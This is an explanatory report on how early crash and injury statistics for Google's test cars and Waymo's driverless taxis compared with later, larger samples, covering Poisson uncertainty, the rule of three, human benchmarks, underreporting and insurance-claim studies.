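# How well early deployment statistics predicted the safety of mature autonomous systems

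## How a safety rate is measured and how uncertain a small count is

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person steering each step. Self-driving cars are the best-known example, and others include drones and medical models that read scans or flag patients at risk. Companies, regulators and insurers start counting failures once a system is in use, and they publish the first safety statistics when there has been little to count. People still rely on these statistics because they can't wait for ten years of data before issuing permits, buying systems or pricing insurance. Some systems now have a much longer record, so their early statistics can be compared with what insurers, fleet operators, medical registries and clinical trials found later. The comparison is relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because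 forecasts of serious failures there also have to start from a short record.

Here, an early figure is a safety rate or comparison published when a system had seen little use. A later figure is the same measure, or the nearest comparable one, from a much larger sample. No fixed number of miles or years separates the two, because a million miles is enough to measure how often minor collisions happen but far too few to measure how often deaths do.

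### Rates, exposure and benchmarks

A safety rate is a number of events divided by exposure, the amount of use over which somebody counted them: miles, flight hours, patients, queries. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, took the 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013, divided by the nearly 3 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year, and got 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For the first half of 2026 the rate was 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026). (NHTSA is the federal road safety agency.)

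A crash rate needs a measure of exposure, such as miles or hours driven, as its denominator. NHTSA's crash data on partly automated cars don't include the miles or hours those cars drove with the automation switched on, so researchers cannot calculate crash rates from them, as *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) explains. The choice of unit can also reverse a comparison. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) reports that US buses crash almost twice as often as passenger cars per mile (408 against 214 crashes per 100 million miles) but less often per hour (4,655 against 5,946 per 100 million hours), because buses are slower and spend more time on each mile.

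A rate means little until it stands next to a benchmark, the rate for humans or for older technology. The usual way to express the comparison is the relative reduction:

relative reduction = 1 − (system rate ÷ benchmark rate)

If a fleet has 3 crashes in a million miles and human drivers would have had 6 over the same distance, the relative reduction is 50%. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 3 crashes.

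### The uncertainty of a count

The number of crashes a fleet has depends partly on luck. If the fleet could drive the same million miles again, it might have one crash or six. Statisticians describe this variation with the Poisson distribution, which fits events that have many chances to happen but a very small probability each time. Its only parameter is the expected count, μ, and the probability of seeing exactly y events is e^(−μ) × μ^y ÷ y!.

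The classic demonstration, retold in the biostatistician James Hanley's course notes *The Poisson Distribution* (2003), uses counts of soldiers killed by horse kicks. Ten army corps had 122 deaths over twenty years, which is 200 corps-years at an average of 0.61 deaths each. From that average alone, the Poisson formula predicts 108.7 corps-years with no deaths, 66.3 with one and 20.2 with two. The actual counts were 109, 65 and 22. A drop from two deaths in one year to none in the next could therefore be chance, and didn't necessarily mean that a corps had become safer.

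One can also work backwards from a count to its 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with it. For a fleet that has had three crashes, the upper limit is 8.77, the expected count at which three or fewer crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 0.62, the expected count at which three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The limits in the table below come from Hanley's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*, except those for 100 events, which follow from the formula for US death statistics in Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues' *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*. The last column assumes that the benchmark predicts exactly twice as many events as the system had.

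| Events observed | 95% interval for the expected count | Interval as multiples of the count | True difference from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 0.21 to 2.92 | 90% fewer to 46% more |
| 11 | 5.49 to 19.68 | 0.50 to 1.79 | 75% fewer to 11% fewer |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 0.81 to 1.22 | 59% fewer to 39% fewer |

The lower three rows would all produce the same headline, "half as many crashes as human drivers". If the fleet had only three crashes, its true crash rate could still be higher than the human rate. With eleven, its true rate is probably lower, though perhaps only slightly. The 50% figure itself isn't very reliable until there are about a hundred crashes. The relative error of a rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the count, so halving the error takes four times as many events. For data up to 2022, the US health statistics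 agency printed an asterisk instead of a death rate when the rate was based on fewer than 20 deaths, a cut-off that Kochanek and colleagues call convenient and somewhat arbitrary.

These calculations assume that events do not come in clumps. In *The Poisson Distribution*, Hanley points out that yearly deaths from plane crashes break this assumption because one crash can kill many people. The number of crashes is closer to a Poisson count. He also describes 708 bus drivers in Northern Ireland who had 1,623 accidents between them in three years. If accidents had struck the drivers at random, about 72 of them should have had none, but 117 did, and more drivers than expected had five or more. Where events clump, the intervals in the table are too narrow. This is a reasonable worry for a fleet whose cars all run the same software, since one defect can cause several crashes in quick succession.

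### Zero events and the rule of three

A new system's record often contains no serious event at all. To see what such a record rules out, take a true rate r and n units of exposure. The expected count is r × n, and the Poisson formula gives a probability of exp(−r × n) that nothing happens. Set this probability to 5% and solve:

exp(−r × n) = 0.05

r × n = −ln 0.05 = 2.996

r ≈ 3 ÷ n

Had the true rate been above 3/n, at least one event would have occurred more than 95% of the time. This is the rule of three. (The table has 3.69 for zero events because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% above its upper limit, where the rule of three leaves 5%.)

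In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it to surgeons, some of whom were then claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. By this rule, a surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can exclude a complication rate above 3%, which is still a high limit for an injury as serious as a severed bile duct.

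Kalra and Paddock likewise asked how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Three divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. With the 2026 rate of 1.02, the distance grows to about 294 million miles, because it takes more miles to show a lower death rate.

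The version of the test that requires the fewest miles is to drive 275 million miles without a death, and even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would usually fail it. Such a fleet would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only about a 22% chance of having none. The chance is 5% for a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles are needed when deaths do occur. Estimating any rate to within 20% takes (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96 events. At the human death rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, it needs about 5 billion miles for an even chance of a statistically significant result, and about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance. For a true improvement of 5%, the distance is 215 billion miles.

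These distances are so large partly because the improvements are so small. For a fleet with half the human death rate, the same formula gives roughly a billion miles, though the approximation is poor when only about six deaths are expected. The waiting times also depend on the size of the fleet. A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on an engineers' mailing list, asked why RAND had assumed only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars, each on the road for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. Fleets have grown well past 100 cars, and Waymo's driverless taxis passed 200 million miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). In the same mailing-list thread, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who defended RAND's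 conclusion and stated its premise that neither the system nor the way people use it changes while the miles accumulate.

### Why minor events settle a question first

The number of events needed for a given precision is the same for deaths and for dents, but dents arrive much sooner. Kalra and Paddock ran their calculations for three human benchmarks:

| Miles needed to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
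|---|---|---|---|
| with no events, that the rate is no higher than the benchmark | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that a fleet 20% better than humans is better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The required distance is shorter still when every crash counts, however minor and whether or not it was reported. Goodall calculates that 222,400 miles without any crash would be enough to match a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver, and notes that Waymo's test cars were already covering that distance every two months in California alone. RAND's figure of 275 million miles is more than a thousand times as large.

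Early figures therefore tend to be about minor events. A low rate of scrapes is good evidence about minor crashes, but extending it to deaths means assuming that the system reduces both in the same proportion. A system may be good at avoiding parking knocks and bad at handling rare, lethal situations. Goodall advises starting with crash rates and then checking each level of severity separately, since fewer light crashes do not excuse an increase in severe ones.

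### What goes uncounted, and against whom one compares

A larger sample narrows the interval but does not correct for underreporting, meaning events that happened but never entered the records. Goodall cites NHTSA estimates that 15% of injury crashes and 24% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police, and that another 9% and 24%, respectively, are reported but don't reach the databases. These estimates come from telephone surveys, in which people may forget small collisions. Kalra and Paddock use a study estimating that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes are missing from the records. Adjusting for these would raise the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles.

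An adjustment of that size can reverse a result. Suppose a fleet has 300 crashes per 100 million miles, all of them recorded. Its crash rate is 58% higher than the human rate of 190 based on reported crashes, but 21% lower than the estimated human rate of 382 that includes unreported crashes.

Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers often run into this problem. Under the Standing General Order, a US rule of 2021, companies must report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, including many that a human driver would not report to the police. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares those reports with a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers, and first has to apply a common threshold to both. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists events as minor as contacts between vehicles at under 2 miles per hour and pedestrians walking into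 the side of a stationary car. Comparing such a list directly with police records makes human drivers look safer than they are relative to the driverless system. If the system's own records are incomplete, the system looks safer than it is.

The result also depends on the choice of benchmark, even when every event is recorded. The average crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so an automated car that only matches it is, in Goodall's words, "somewhere between drunk and sober". Goodall estimated the difference using a study that had filmed more than 3,500 volunteers over 30 million miles of ordinary driving. Drivers who were sober, rested, attentive and cautious crashed 33% less than drivers overall. A fleet that crashes 30% less than average would therefore still crash about 5% more often than these careful drivers.

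Alcohol accounts for almost none of that 33%. Counting only sober driving lowers the rate from 2,020 to 2,010 crashes per 100 million miles, while counting only attentive driving lowers it to 1,350. A benchmark that is fair for small collisions can still be badly off for fatal ones, because alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%, according to figures that Kalra and Paddock cite.

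National crash rates also combine city streets with empty highways and old cars with new ones, so they don't match the conditions of a fleet of recent cars in a few cities. In 2015 and 2016, comparisons with two benchmarks gave opposite results for Google's test cars. The human rate also changes over time. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, which led Kalra and Paddock to call the human benchmark a moving target.

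When a later crash rate differs from an early one, chance is the first explanation to consider. If a fleet has 3 crashes in its first million miles and 700 in the next hundred million, its rate has more than doubled, from 3 to 7 per million miles. But 7 is within the 95% interval for the early rate, 0.62 to 8.77, so chance alone could explain the difference. If the fleet had instead had 11 crashes in its first million miles and a later rate of 25 per million, the later rate would be well above the early upper limit of 19.68. Chance would then be a poor explanation, and one would have to look for a change in the reporting rules, the operating conditions or the cars.

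## Google's test cars in 2015 and 2016

Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009 and renamed the project Waymo in 2016. Each test car carried a trained safety driver who could take over from the automation. By the autumn of 2015, the cars had driven just over 1.2 million miles in autonomous mode and been in 11 crashes. Two research teams compared that record with that of human drivers, within a few months of each other, and disagreed about whether the cars or the human drivers crashed more.

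### The Michigan study

Schoettle and Sivak, of the University of Michigan, published first, with *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* in October 2015. They had data on three of the ten companies with Californian test permits, though Google accounted for 99% of the miles. The self-driving cars had eleven crashes in 1,214,626 miles, or 9.1 per million miles, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 16.3. The rate for ordinary cars, based on police reports, was 1.9 per million miles.

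California made test companies report every crash, so Schoettle and Sivak corrected the human rate for underreporting. They used NHTSA's estimate that 60% of damage-only crashes and 24% of injury crashes go unreported. If 60% are missing, the records hold the other 40%, and the correction factor is 1 ÷ 0.40 = 2.5. For injury crashes it is 1 ÷ 0.76 = 1.32. The national mix of crashes then gives:

| Type of crash | Share of reported crashes | Reported, per million miles | Factor | Corrected, per million miles |
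|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 71.5% | 1.36 | 2.5 | 3.40 |
| Injury | 28.0% | 0.53 | 1.32 | 0.70 |
| Fatal | 0.5% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 100% | 1.9 | | 4.1 |

Damage-only crashes account for over 90% of the increase, so the corrected rate depends mainly on the 60% estimate. Schoettle and Sivak's 95% interval for the corrected rate, 3.5 to 4.7, accounts for sampling error but not for uncertainty in the 60% estimate.

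Because this interval overlaps with the test cars' interval of 4.5 to 16.3, they concluded that the cars might still be safer than human drivers. But the overlap is tiny, and luck is a poor explanation for the gap. If the cars' true rate were 4.1, they would average about five crashes over that distance and have eleven or more only about 1% of the time.

A better explanation is that the test cars' 11 crashes included contacts that did no damage, while the human rate, even after the correction, covers only crashes bad enough to meet the threshold for a police report. Goodall (2021) rejects the Michigan comparison for this reason in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*.

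Four people had minor injuries, a rate of 3.29 per million miles, compared with a corrected human rate of 1.02. The published interval of 0.90 to 8.42 is too narrow because it treats the injuries as independent, although all four people were hurt in two crashes.

Some press coverage erred in the other direction. Fortune (2015) reported that self-driving cars "actually have a lower fatality rate", since nobody had died. At the human death rate, one would expect 0.013 deaths in 1.2 million miles. By the rule of three, zero deaths over that distance rules out only death rates more than about 200 times the human rate. Michigan Public (2015) read the study as evidence that driverless cars are safer overall, and printed Google's reply that its car had never caused a collision.

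### The Virginia Tech study

In January 2016, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues published *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, a study commissioned by Google. They counted 11 crashes in 1,266,611 miles up to the end of October 2015, or 8.7 per million miles. These were almost certainly the same 11 crashes, since both teams also listed five Google crashes that happened under manual control.

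Blanco and colleagues sorted the test cars' crashes by severity, along with those of the filmed volunteers whose driving Goodall later used for his careful-driver benchmark. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2016) defines a Level 1 crash as one involving an airbag deployment, towing, a rollover, a violent change of speed or an injury that needs a doctor. Level 2 means at least $1,500 of damage or a hard jolt, and Level 3 is a contact with minimal damage. The researchers left out Level 4, a tyre clipping a kerb at little risk to anyone. The counts below come from Blanco, Atwood and colleagues' slides, *Safety on City Streets*. The rates and Poisson intervals follow from the counts and the mileage.

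| Severity | Test cars: crashes | Per million miles (95% interval) | Filmed human drivers: crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 2 | 1.6 (0.2 to 5.7) | 120 | 3.5 |
| Level 2 | 2 | 1.6 (0.2 to 5.7) | 179 | 5.3 |
| Level 3 | 7 | 5.5 (2.2 to 11.4) | 633 | 18.6 |

For the main comparison they kept only Levels 1 and 2, the crashes that a driver would be expected to report. That left four crashes, or 3.2 per million miles, compared with 4.2 for human drivers. The human figure is the national rate of 1.9 corrected for unreported crashes, much as Schoettle and Sivak had done, and not a rate from the filmed cars. The two teams therefore had nearly the same human rates (4.1 and 4.2) and raw rates for the test cars (9.1 and 8.7). They reached opposite results only because one team counted seven light collisions that the other left out.

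Leaving out the seven light collisions was reasonable, because the human rate contains few collisions that light. But that left only four crashes, so the 95% interval for the test cars' rate was wide, at about 0.9 to 8.1 per million miles. If two of the seven had been classed as Level 2, the test cars' rate would have been 4.7, which is higher than the human rate.

Such borderline cases are common. Goodall tried to apply the same levels to later Californian crash reports but gave up. The level of a minor collision could depend on the price of the sensor it broke, and neck pain reported the next day could move a crash with no damage from Level 3 to Level 1.

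The human crash rate was also uncertain. Blanco and colleagues' estimates ranged from 2.75 to 9.87 crashes per million miles, depending on the share of crashes assumed to go unreported. At the low end, the test cars again look worse than human drivers. Police are known to have learned of 46 of the 299 Level 1 and 2 crashes among the filmed volunteers.

Virginia Tech's press release, *National crash rate for conventional vehicles*, said in its headline that human drivers had a higher crash rate than self-driving cars. The text added that there were too few severe crashes to conclude this with strong confidence. The researchers' slides call the two rates for reportable crashes "not different".

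The comparison that used every crash on both sides provided better evidence. Blanco and colleagues estimated that human drivers had 20.2 crashes per million miles, with an interval of 17.7 to 23.0, after weighting the volunteers by age because the study had recruited too many young and old drivers. Goodall quotes their interval for the test cars as 2.6 to 22.8 and calls the evidence weak because the two intervals overlap. Adding up the limits for the three levels gives exactly that wide interval, but doing so assumes that all three could be at their extremes at once. Calculated from the eleven crashes together, the interval is 4.3 to 15.5, well below the human range.

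This comparison may not count crashes the same way for both groups. About 60% of the volunteers' Level 3 crashes were road departures, a category that includes many kerb strikes, while all eleven of the test cars' crashes were with other vehicles. The software may have kept the test cars on the road better, or Google may not have counted brushes with a kerb as crashes, whereas the volunteers' cameras recorded them.

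Mismatched comparisons between automated vehicles and human drivers kept appearing. Goodall describes one that compared Google's rate of 21.2 crashes of any kind per million miles with a rate of 0.5 from California Highway Patrol records, which leave out crashes on local streets and minor collisions. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), Banerjee and colleagues used 42 crashes in California to conclude in 2018 that automated vehicles were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers.

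### Why other drivers kept hitting them

In eight of the eleven crashes, another driver rear-ended the test car, usually while it was stopped or moving slowly in traffic. Neither team found the test cars at fault in any crash. Their behaviour may still have contributed, since a car that stops where other drivers don't expect it to will get hit more often, even if it breaks no rule.

Goodall tested this on a larger sample of every crash reported by companies testing in California between October 2014 and March 2020. Other drivers hit automated cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles (14.2 to 20.7), compared with 3.6 times (3.0 to 4.3) for the filmed human drivers. Part of the gap came from where the companies tested. On streets lined with shops and offices, the human rate was 7.6 (6.1 to 9.4). Waymo, which tested mostly on such streets in suburban Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4 (7.5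 to 14.0), and the two intervals overlap. Cruise, which tested in downtown San Francisco, had a rate of 43.6, but the filmed drivers covered too few dense city streets for a fair comparison with Cruise.

Google's automated cars were struck from behind more often than human-driven cars on commercial streets, and most of the difference came from crashes in which the struck car was stopped. Stopped automated cars were hit 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 for human drivers. For moving cars, the rates were closer, at 8.4 for automated cars and 6.5 for human drivers. Goodall infers that if the software contributed, the cause was more likely when and where the cars stopped than sudden braking. Journalists had noticed that the cars came to a full stop at every stop sign and before turning right on red.

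The rate showed no clear trend up to 2020. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) later found that other drivers hit Waymo's driverless cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. That figure is based on 13 crashes, counting only those serious enough to report to the police.

### What the safety driver hides

Both teams measured the car and its safety driver together, so they could not count crashes that the driver prevented by taking over. Goodall reports 159,840 unplanned takeovers in 3,669,472 miles of testing in California between September 2014 and November 2018, or one every 23 miles across all companies. Google's cars needed far fewer. In 2017 Waymo reported 63 takeovers in about 350,000 miles, or 180 per million. If one in 50 of those prevented a crash, the safety drivers prevented 3.6 crashes per million miles, which is more than Virginia Tech's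 headline rate of 3.2.

Safety drivers may also have caused a few crashes. Two of the eleven happened while the driver was taking over, and without them the Michigan rate falls from 9.1 to 7.5. Schoettle and Sivak kept both because the car was driving itself when the trouble began and nothing suggested that it would have avoided the crash. Waymo later simulated what its cars would have done if the driver had not taken over, and *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* counts the simulated collisions along with the real ones.

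The operating conditions were also easy. Google's cars drove mostly in Mountain View and a little in Austin, only where the company had detailed maps, and avoided snow. People drove them manually for about 43% of their distance, and Google did not publish how it chose between manual and autonomous driving. No head-on crash occurred, but Schoettle and Sivak point out that the cars may have met few situations that could lead to one.

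### Disengagement reports

California also required companies to report a yearly count of disengagements, occasions when the automation failed or the safety driver had to take over for safety. Since every company had to publish its count, people used it to rank companies. The World Economic Forum's *How safe are robot drivers?* (2016) compared Delphi, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz by their takeovers, which it expressed as a percentage of miles, as if each one lasted a mile. A commentator used Waymo's 63 takeovers in 2017 to argue that its cars were still less safe than human drivers. Techdirt's *Slowing Down Driverless Cars Would Be A Fatal Mistake* criticises this argument for reading too much into limited data.

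The takeover rate does not measure crashes, and it depends heavily on the safety driver. A cautious driver who intervenes early raises the rate while making the test safer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the reports omit the type of road, that companies differ in what they report, and that the rate can fall without any change to the software, because drivers come to trust the car.

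Direct tests of whether few disengagements predict few crashes are hard to find, and the Californian data could hardly support one, because only Waymo and Cruise, of the 46 companies that tested there, had more than four crashes in which their cars were struck from behind. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) reports that both companies had about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles between December 2017 and November 2019. Yet in Goodall's data, which cover more than twice as long a period, other drivers hit Cruise's cars from behind four times as often as Waymo's. San Francisco's traffic may explain much of that difference, but the disengagement rates did not reflect it.

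The state dropped the measure when it changed its rules on April 28, 2026 (California State Assembly hearing paper, 2026). Companies must now report a takeover only when it responds to a system failure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles expects this to end the "overreporting of routine, non-safety-related deactivations".

### What a reader would have forecast

Taken at face value, the 2015 Michigan estimate implied that these cars would crash a little more than twice as often as human drivers. Virginia Tech's headline figure implied about 24% fewer reportable crashes, and its less publicised comparison of all crashes implied 57% fewer. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars later had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles.

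The Virginia Tech data on reportable crashes were compatible with anything from 80% fewer crashes to about 90% more than the human rate of 4.2, and the later result fell within that range. The Michigan interval ran from 10% more crashes than the corrected human rate of 4.1 to four times as many. More miles counted the same way would have narrowed that interval around the wrong answer. Every car in both studies had a safety driver on board, so a forecast for driverless cars also required a guess about how many crashes those drivers had prevented.

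## Waymo's driverless cars, from one million miles to 271 million

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. With nobody at the wheel, there was no longer a safety driver whose rescues had to be guessed at. Waymo also publishes its driverless mileage, which other companies don't, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund.)

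*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered the first 7.14 million driverless miles, up to October 2023. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by the same team, went up to 56.7 million miles, and Waymo's Safety Impact page now covers 271.3 million, through June 2026. The table groups their figures by outcome. The interval at 56.7 million miles is the published one. The others are calculated from the crash counts, on the assumption that the human benchmark is exact.

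| Outcome | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1 million | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Any injury | 7.14 million, first count | 3 | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% (56% to 97%) |
| Any injury | 7.14 million, recount | 4 | 0.56 | 2.80 | 80% (49% to 95%) |
| Any injury | 271.3 million | 182 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
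| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 56.7 million | – | – | – | 96% (87% to 99%) |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 271.3 million | 15 | 0.06 | 1.49 | 96% (94% to 98%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 71.1 million | 34 | 0.48 | 1.65 | 71% (59% to 80%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 271.3 million | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

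### What three injury crashes could show

In their first million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 20 contacts with other vehicles or objects. Kusano and colleagues list 11 as meeting the federal reporting criteria. Three were reported to the police, and nobody was hurt. By the rule of three, zero injury crashes in a million miles excludes only rates above 3 per million. Human drivers in Phoenix, where most of these crashes happened, had 1.81 injury crashes per million miles, so they would have had about a 16% chance of driving the same distance without one.

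The next figure, 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, was based on three crashes, since 0.41 × 7.14 million miles is 2.9. Dividing the limits for a count of three (0.62 and 8.77) by the mileage gives an interval of 0.09 to 1.23 per million. This interval easily includes the later rate of 0.67 and is well below the human benchmark of 2.80, which equals about 20 injury crashes over the same distance. Three crashes were enough to show that the cars injured people less often than human drivers did, but the true reduction could have been anywhere from about half to nearly all.

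Kusano and colleagues kept the rate of 0.41 when they revised the study in July 2024, but their October 2024 version gave a rate of 0.6 and a reduction of 80%. They had added a fourth crash, which Waymo had reported as "unknown" severity although the written description mentioned someone going to hospital. Adding this crash to the other three raised the rate by a third.

The intervals printed in the study are wider than those in the table because the code in its appendix halves the 5% error rate twice, which produces 97.5% intervals labeled as 95%. This changed the conclusion about injury crashes in Phoenix. The printed interval extends to 1.01 times the human rate, so the study reports the result as not statistically significant. A true 95% interval ends at 0.91, so the result would be significant.

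Since October 2023, Waymo's cars have had about 178 injury crashes in 264 million miles, or 0.67 per million miles. The difference between this and the recounted early rate of 0.56 is not evidence that the rate rose or fell.

The early rate of crashes with an airbag deployment was too pessimistic. It was 0.48 per million miles over the first 71.1 million miles and about 0.23 over the next 200 million, a bigger drop than chance would explain. The human benchmark, which depends on where the cars drive, barely changed, so easier streets probably don't explain the drop. Better software is a more likely explanation.

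The 95% reduction in serious injuries is again based on three crashes, against 58 expected. Waymo also reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and the Atlanta area, because it had none there. The rule of three then gives a reduction of at least 70% in Los Angeles, over 67 million miles, and at least 16% in Austin. The 8.6 million miles in Atlanta are too few to rule out a rate higher than that of human drivers.

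Waymo's cars do best where vehicles cross paths and worst in front-to-rear collisions, which account for 88 of the 182 injury crashes. That is only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes than expected from the benchmark. The Waymo was probably the car in front in most of them, since Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, according to Streetsblog SF (2026).

### Why the benchmark moved

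Between the two studies, the human benchmark rose by about a third, from 2.80 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which is probably more than human driving worsened. About half of the rise comes from a change in the mix of cities, because the benchmark averages each city's human rate, weighted by Waymo's mileage there. Phoenix, where the human rate was 1.81, had 75% of the first 7.14 million miles. San Francisco, where it was 5.82, had nearly all the rest. Phoenix's share fell to 55% by January 2025, based on mileage reported in InsideEVs, and to 34% by June 2026. Applying the old city rates to the 2026 mileage in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles gives an average of 3.30.

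Most of the remaining rise comes from differences within each city. The early benchmark used one human crash rate for all the surface streets in a county, but taxi passengers tend to travel through dense districts, where human drivers crash more. Waymo now splits each city into small map cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the distance its own cars drive there. The San Francisco benchmark is now 6.71, and the average for the three cities is 3.72. Adding Austin and Atlanta raises the average to 3.77.

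Reweighting raises Waymo's reduction in those three cities only slightly, from 79% with the old city rates to 82%. The mix of cities affects the combined figure more. Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities (0.52 to 0.86 per million miles), while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, and the combined figure can improve just because the fleet drives a larger share of its miles in San Francisco.

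The injury benchmark also includes a correction for underreporting, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be 74%. The airbag benchmark has no such correction, and the reduction measured against it is also 82%.

Another adjustment affects the older studies of Google's test cars. A collision between two human-driven cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. A fleet operator counts only its own vehicles, so the matching human rate is the number of crashed vehicles per mile. For the United States in 2022, Waymo gives 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Kusano and colleagues call confusing the two rates a pervasive error in this literature.

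The Michigan and Virginia Tech studies started from a human rate of 1.9, which also counted crashes rather than the vehicles in them. Counting vehicles, at about 1.8 per crash, would raise Michigan's corrected benchmark from 4.1 to roughly 7.4 per million miles. At that rate, Google's test cars would have been expected to have about nine crashes. They had eleven, an unremarkable difference. The same change would turn Virginia Tech's 24% reduction into nearly 60%, close to what IIHS found a decade later.

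The early comparison for crashes of every severity was inconclusive because estimates of the human crash rate varied widely, a problem that more driverless miles could not solve. Kusano and colleagues first compared Waymo's 8.8 crashes per million miles with a human rate of 21.2, a 58% reduction. They later used a human rate of 9.67, based on a different estimate of unreported crashes, which cut the reduction to about 10%. A study of ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, whose cars carried recording equipment, had found 64.9 crashes per million miles.

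### Insurance claims

Insurers also record crashes through liability claims, which are third parties' demands for compensation for injury or damage. Insurers pay these claims when their customer is responsible, so researchers use them as a proxy for at-fault crashes. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of these claims. The studies compared Waymo with human drivers from the same postal areas, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*.

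The first study, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, covered 3.8 million driverless miles and found no injury claims and 76% fewer damage claims than the human benchmark. By 25.3 million miles, there were 2 injury claims and 9 damage claims, compared with the 26 and 78 expected from the benchmark. Those are reductions of 92% and 88%, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* gives the same figures.

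Waymo still describes the first result as having "completely eliminated bodily injury claims". With no claims in 3.8 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about three divided by 3.8, or 0.79 claims per million miles. The second study implies a human rate of 1.03, so the first result supported a reduction of at least 23% at that confidence level. It was some evidence of an advantage, since human drivers would have had no claims over that distance only about 2% of the time. But a fleet with 0.4 injury claims per million miles, five times the rate that Waymo turned out to have, would have had no claims 22% of the time.

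The early damage figure is based on about three claims where 12 were expected. The 95% interval for that reduction is 25% to 95%, which includes the later figure of 88%. Even the second study's 92% reduction in injury claims is uncertain, because it is based on only two claims and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 99%.

The second study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more modern safety equipment. Waymo still had 86% fewer damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so little of the difference is due to Waymo's cars being newer.

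### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026 IIHS published the analysis by Teoh and colleagues, who did not work for Waymo. They used the crash reports that companies filed under the Standing General Order from 2021 to 2024. Until a 2025 amendment, the order also covered very minor events, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park.

The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate reports, then dropped crashes off public roads, those where the automation was not engaged, and events that were not real crashes, about a quarter of the total. That left 736 crashes. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, for example, but not if someone complained of pain and left the scene.

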